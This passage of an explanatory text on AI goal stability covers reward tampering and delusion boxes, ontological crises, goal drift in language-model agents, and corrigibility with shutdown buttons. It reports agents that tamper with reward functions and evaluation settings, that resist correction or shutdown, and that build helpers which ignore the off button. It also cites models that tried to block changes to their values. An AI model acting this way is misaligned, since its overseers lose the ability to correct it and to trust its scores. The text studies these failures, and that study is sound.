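Only the realistic robot has a reason to refuse the easier goal. The hedonistic robot takes it because the fifth step doesn't hold for that robot. The third step doesn't hold for the ignorant robot, which predicts that it will go on delivering parcels whichever goal it has. It therefore sees no difference between the options and could take the easier goal by accident.

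In symbols, an agent choosing at time $t$ maximises one of two sums:

$$\text{hedonistic: } \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k \ge t} \gamma^{k-t}\, u_{k+1}\Big] \qquad\qquad \text{ignorant or realistic: } \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k \ge t} \gamma^{k-t}\, u_t\Big]$$

Here $u_t$ is the agent's current objective and $u_{k+1}$ is the one it will have after step $k$. The ignorant and realistic agents use the same sum but predict their own later actions differently.

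Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent starts with the best policy for its objective, every policy it later adopts will serve that objective equally well in the situations it actually meets. The agent can still rewrite its code to run faster. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) gave an earlier proof for agents that change themselves only when they strictly gain from it. The newer proof also covers changes that leave the agent no better or worse off.

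Both the theorem and Omohundro's argument assume that the agent knows what each change would do. A realistic robot that lacks this knowledge could still lose its goal by installing a route planner it believes is better. The goal-image planners described earlier are closest to the ignorant type. Their models predict what the camera will see but do not represent the stored photograph, so the planners have no reason to protect or replace it.

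### Tampering with the score

An agent can also keep its objective but raise its score by changing the process that produces the score, which is called reward tampering. Omohundro's example is a chess robot that has to maximise the number in its register of games won, and can increase that number without playing. The delivery robot that looks into room B through a window is only reward hacking, because it doesn't change the scoring process. It would be tampering if it replaced its camera feed with a picture of room B.

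Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, studied this problem in 2011 with an imaginary device called a delusion box. The box sits between the world and the agent's senses, and the agent can program it to show anything. They considered four idealised agents with unlimited computing power:

- A reinforcement-learning agent receives its reward as part of what it observes, so it programs the box to show the maximum reward.
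- A goal-seeking agent has to make a certain observation as soon as possible, so it programs the box to show that observation.
- A prediction-seeking agent earns a point for each correct prediction, so it programs the box to show something easy to predict.
- A knowledge-seeking agent tries to rule out as many theories about its environment as it can. The box would show it only what it had programmed, so it has no lasting use for the box.

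The reinforcement-learning agent may use the box without being certain that it exists. If its average reward without the box is $\bar r$, it will use the box once its confidence that the box exists passes $1/(2 - \bar r)$, if not sooner. For an average reward of 0.8, this threshold is about 83%.

Once a reward-maximizing agent's reward is at the maximum, the agent can lose reward only if something changes its code. Ring and Orseau therefore argue that, under some simplifying conditions, it would behave like an agent whose only aim is to survive. The knowledge-seeking agent avoids this problem, but its objective doesn't include practical tasks such as delivering parcels.

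#### Judging plans by the present reward function

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, analyse a remedy that goes back to Jürgen Schmidhuber. When an agent at time $k$ evaluates a plan, it should score every predicted state by the reward function it has now:

$$\sum_{t > k} R(S_t;\, \Theta_t) \quad\text{becomes}\quad \sum_{t > k} R(S_t;\, \Theta_k),$$

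where $S_t$ is the state at time $t$ and $\Theta_t$ stands for the reward function in use at that time.

Their example is a grid where an agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. People want diamonds, but the initial reward function rewards rocks and deducts points for diamonds. A simulated user corrects the function if the agent passes by. The agent can also change the function itself by stepping on certain squares. An agent that maximises whatever reward it will receive changes the function so that both objects earn points, then collects both.

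An agent that scores plans by its present reward function has no reason to do this. Its behavior still depends on how it predicts its later actions. The realistic robot takes into account that a new reward function would change those actions, so it avoids the user and gathers rocks. The ignorant robot plans as though its present function would choose all its later actions, so it has no reason to avoid the user or to step on the squares. It accepts the correction and gathers diamonds.

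The analysis assumes that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. If people could read the robot's objective, for example, the robot might change it to win their trust. The remedy also does not correct a wrong reward function or protect the function's inputs. A robot that tapes a photograph of room B over its camera gets a perfect score from its unchanged reward function.

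To prevent this, *Model-based Utility Functions* proposes scoring what the agent believes about the world instead of what it currently observes. If the robot's model includes the fact that it has just covered its camera, the model will still place the robot in the corridor, and the photograph adds nothing to its score. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* concedes that the model has to be accurate, but points out that an inaccurate model also causes simpler disasters. For example, a person can die by mistaking a pistol for a hair dryer.

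Everitt and colleagues add that the reward function must interpret the agent's beliefs correctly, and that observations must sometimes reveal whether the task is done. If nobody opens the parcel, the robot's beliefs may contain nothing about the vase inside.

They also wrote that agents at the time mostly lacked the ability to tamper seriously. But OpenAI says that in July 2026 several of its agents changed evaluation settings on the company's research computers.

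### When the model changes under the goal

An objective that scores beliefs can fail when learning changes how the agent represents them. Suppose the robot's latent state has two numbers, the probability of being in room B and the probability of being in room A, and its objective is to maximize the first. If retraining swaps the two numbers, the robot will go to room A even though its objective hasn't changed. A fixed cost function like LeCun's has the same weakness if its input is a latent state whose representation the agent keeps learning.

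Everitt and colleagues show that a realistic agent can have a reason to preserve its world model, because a new model would give its later actions a different aim. To keep its aim, the agent could refuse to learn, or it could accept the new model and adjust its reward function to match.

#### Translating the goal

The new model may also lack the things that the goal refers to. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) describes an agent that has to keep a region at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts quantum physics, its new model may contain no clearly defined atoms. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis. An ontology is the set of states or objects that a model uses to describe the world.

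His solution is to translate each new state into the old states it most resembles. The translation $\phi$ gives the probability that new state $s'$ corresponds to old state $s$, and the value of the new state is

$$U_{\text{new}}(s') = \sum_s \phi(s \mid s')\, U_{\text{old}}(s).$$

To find $\phi$, a program also looks for a translation $\psi$ from old states to new ones. A good pair lets each model stand in for the other. For every action $x$, translating a new state into the old model, predicting what follows there and translating back should give nearly the same result as predicting with the new model:

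$$T^x_{\text{new}} \approx \psi\, T^x_{\text{old}}\, \phi,$$

where $T^x$ is a table of transition probabilities. The same should hold in the other direction and for what the agent observes.

De Blanc tested this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells and then learns there are five. It can move left or right, and it can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. The table shows the best translation the program found in ten attempts, rounded slightly. The last row applies this translation to a second goal that gives the four old cells values of 0, 2, 4 and 10.

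| New cell | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corresponding old cell | 1 | 2 | 2 or 3, equally likely | 3 | 4 |
| Value if the goal is the right end | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Value under the second goal | 0 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 10 |

Both results are sensible. The agent still goes to the right end, and the extra cell in the middle gets a value halfway between its neighbours'.

De Blanc calls the method ad hoc, and it takes too much computation for large models. It also can't add distinctions that were missing from the old goal. Suppose the robot's old model had a state "parcel delivered", while the new one separates "delivered intact" from "delivered broken". If both translate to the old state, the robot will value them equally. The dispatcher would have to say which one they want.

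An agent could avoid the crisis by defining its goal only in terms of what it observes, since its sensors stay the same. De Blanc rejects this because people care about the world, not about the agent's inputs. Such a goal also gives the agent a reason to use a delusion box. A goal photograph is a partial solution because engineers can run it through the new encoder, so the goal and the predictions at least use the same latent states, but a cost network trained on the old latent states has to be retrained.

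### Drifting from the goal during a long task

Most language-model agents receive their goal as text at the start of a conversation. The agent's behaviour can move away from that goal even though the text stays the same, which researchers call goal drift.

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested four models as portfolio managers in a simulated stock market. They first instructed each agent either to maximise profits or to minimise carbon emissions, and offered stocks that forced it to choose between the two. They then showed it news stories and emails that supported the other goal but never ordered it to change. The drift score measures how much less of its budget the agent invested according to its goal under this pressure than without it. If the share fell from 80% to 60%, the score is 0.2.

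With simple instructions, the scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for agents told to maximise profits and from 0.25 to 0.37 for those told to minimise emissions. Telling the agents that the assigned goal was their "one and only goal" nearly eliminated the drift.

This was not enough when the agents had to change course. In a harder test, the agent first pursued profit as an instrumental goal, to raise money for its final goal of cutting emissions, and then had to switch back to the final goal. All four models drifted more after longer periods of pursuing profit. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs, and even after 64 steps it only occasionally failed to sell wrong stocks it already held. Similarly, a robot that has spent weeks charging so that it can deliver parcels might keep charging when a parcel arrives.

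Losing track of old text probably doesn't fully explain the agents' drift. When the researchers replaced the profit-seeking period with meaningless filler of the same length, drift was usually much lower. When they kept the period but replaced the agent's own messages with random strings, drift increased with the number of such messages. This suggests the agents were copying their earlier behaviour, although most of the correlations supporting this explanation were not statistically significant.

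#### Newer models

In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the market test with models from 2025. The newer models showed almost no drift over 30 steps of pressure. The researchers then had them take over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted for 30 steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued its mistakes, while GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini reliably returned to the original goal.

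The handover was harder when the goal had also changed partway through. After a 32-step first phase, only GPT-5.1 consistently recovered within ten steps. Most other models identified the right goal and invested new money accordingly, but did not sell the stocks they had inherited. These results matter for teams of agents that pass work to one another, since one weak agent could mislead the rest. A smaller test of ranking emergency-room patients suggests that the effect depends heavily on the setting.

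Agents lose track of specific rules more easily than the main goal. In *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (2026), Mistral Large 3 had to include an incident number in every reply and never use bullet points. By the thirteenth turn, it still included the number every time but used bullet points in 63% of its replies. In three of the four models compared, compliance with prohibitions fell more than compliance with requirements. One possible reason is that every reply with an incident number gives the model another example to copy, while a reply without bullet points just looks like ordinary prose.

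Summarising can also delete rules. When a conversation becomes too long for a model to read at once, many systems summarise the earlier part, a step called compaction. *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) placed 20 project rules, such as a limit of seven retries instead of the usual three, in an 88-turn conversation. On average, 91% of them survived one compaction and 62% survived two. Storing the rules outside the conversation, as the paper proposes, avoids this loss.

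Agents also abandon some rules more readily than others. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) found that three models tended to break instructions that conflicted with security or privacy, but resisted pressure to give up security or privacy. An attacker could exploit this by inventing a security problem that seems to justify ignoring a legitimate instruction.

The best current agents rarely lose the main goal in ordinary work. *3D GameDev Arena* (November 2026) had agents build browser games over several hours, using about a thousand model calls and several compactions. On large tasks, the share of GPT-6.1 Sol's work that followed its initial plan fell from 100% to 91.4% in the last quarter of the run, but all of it still served the goal. Nearly all the departures from the plan were useful, such as adding features approved later. For Kimi K3, 96.1% of the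 work served the goal, or 99.3% excluding violations of process rules. These agents did not face the persistent pressure of the market tests.

### Stability against correction

An agent that reliably keeps its goal will also keep a mistaken one. Suppose the robot gets points for leaving parcels on the blue mat, and someone has moved the mat to the kitchen. An engineer comes to change the objective to "parcels in room B". If the robot is realistic, it makes the same calculation as for the easier goal and values keeping its present objective at 8 and accepting the new one at 0. Under its present objective, it rates the correction as badly as it would rate sabotage. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) point out in *Corrigibility* that this remains true even if the robot knows that the engineer intended a different goal all along.

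They call an agent corrigible if it cooperates with what its makers regard as a correction. As a test case, they consider an agent with a shutdown button and ask for an objective that meets five conditions:

- The agent shuts down when someone presses the button.
- It does not try to prevent people from pressing it.
- It does not press the button itself or get people to press it.
- Any new agents or programs it creates also obey the button.
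- Otherwise, it pursues its normal goal.

Designers can reward the robot for shutting down, but the right reward is hard to set. If normal work is worth 8 and shutting down is worth 5, the robot will give up almost 3 points to prevent a button press it is sure will come. If shutting down is worth 10, it will give up almost 2 points to bring about a press, perhaps by misbehaving so that someone presses the button. A reward of 8 removes both incentives, but it becomes too low if a faster lift makes deliveries more valuable.

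A method due to Stuart Armstrong, called utility indifference, adjusts the reward automatically. If $U_N$ is the normal objective and $U_S$ is the objective of shutting down, the robot receives $U_N$ when nobody presses the button and $U_S + f(a)$ when someone does, where

$$f(a) = \mathbb{E}[U_N \mid \text{not pressed}, a] - \mathbb{E}[U_S \mid \text{pressed}, a].$$

This makes the two outcomes equally valuable after any action $a$, so the robot has no incentive to change the chance of a press. But Soares and colleagues show that it still fails three of the five conditions.

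The first failure is that the robot can build helpers that don't obey the button. Suppose it is programming a cart, and making the cart obey the button would take one extra minute. The robot won't spend the minute, because $f$ compensates it for whatever goes wrong after a press.

The other two failures arise because the robot plans as if nobody will press the button. Suppose its deliveries are worth 10 if the lift works and 0 if it doesn't, and both are equally likely. Waiting to find out is worth 5. If the robot builds a device that presses the button whenever the lift is broken, the button stays unpressed only when the lift works, so the formula gives this plan a value of 10. The robot therefore arranges its own shutdown to avoid bad news. By the same reasoning, it might disable something that would press the button after good news.

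#### Penalties, indifference and learning

Engineers could instead penalise resistance, as with the penalty of 40 that kept the robot from swerving around an employee. Soares and colleagues object that the agent would still have a reason to look for ways to resist that the penalty doesn't cover. They compare this to adding a cooling element to fix a toaster that burns bread. The objection is much stronger for an agent that can invent new strategies than for a robot that can only swerve or stop.

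The agent in the rock-and-diamond grid that ignored future changes to its reward function had nothing to gain by avoiding the user, so the user could correct it. But it also would not protect its objective from an accident or an attacker. Everitt and colleagues say the choice of design depends on whether protection or correction matters more.

A third approach is to make the agent uncertain about its objective and have it treat corrections as evidence. Suppose the robot assigns a 60% probability to the dispatcher wanting parcels on the mat and 40% to room B. Going straight to the mat has an expected value of 0.6. Asking first carries a penalty of 0.1 but reveals where the dispatcher wants the parcels, so its expected value is 0.9. The robot therefore asks, and it has a reason to accept the correction.

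Soares and colleagues reply that the agent's rule for interpreting people can be wrong too. If the designers wrongly told the robot that the dispatcher's answers are no better than a coin toss, the robot would learn nothing from "stop". In their own example, an agent has to maximise people's inner satisfaction. It learns from people which drugs satisfy them most, but resists being switched off when they object to the drugs. Everitt and colleagues accept that a learning agent may ignore a correction it misjudges, and suggest combining the two approaches. The agent would learn its objective from people, but plan as though nobody would change its method of learning, so it would have no reason to stop them from changing it.

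Menon and colleagues warn that language-model agents that resist drift may also resist correction. In one of their tests, an agent pursued profit for 15 steps before the researchers rewrote its original instructions to demand lower emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept to the old goal, either because they missed the change or because they gave more weight to their earlier actions. GPT-5.1, which best resisted drift, switched immediately, so an agent can ignore pressure from emails and still accept a change to its instructions.

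However, the agents in this test could not prevent the change, because the researchers made it between steps. Other research suggests that some models would try. Arike and colleagues cite 2024 work by Ryan Greenblatt and others in which language models sometimes tried to stop people from modifying their values, even though they had not been prompted to.
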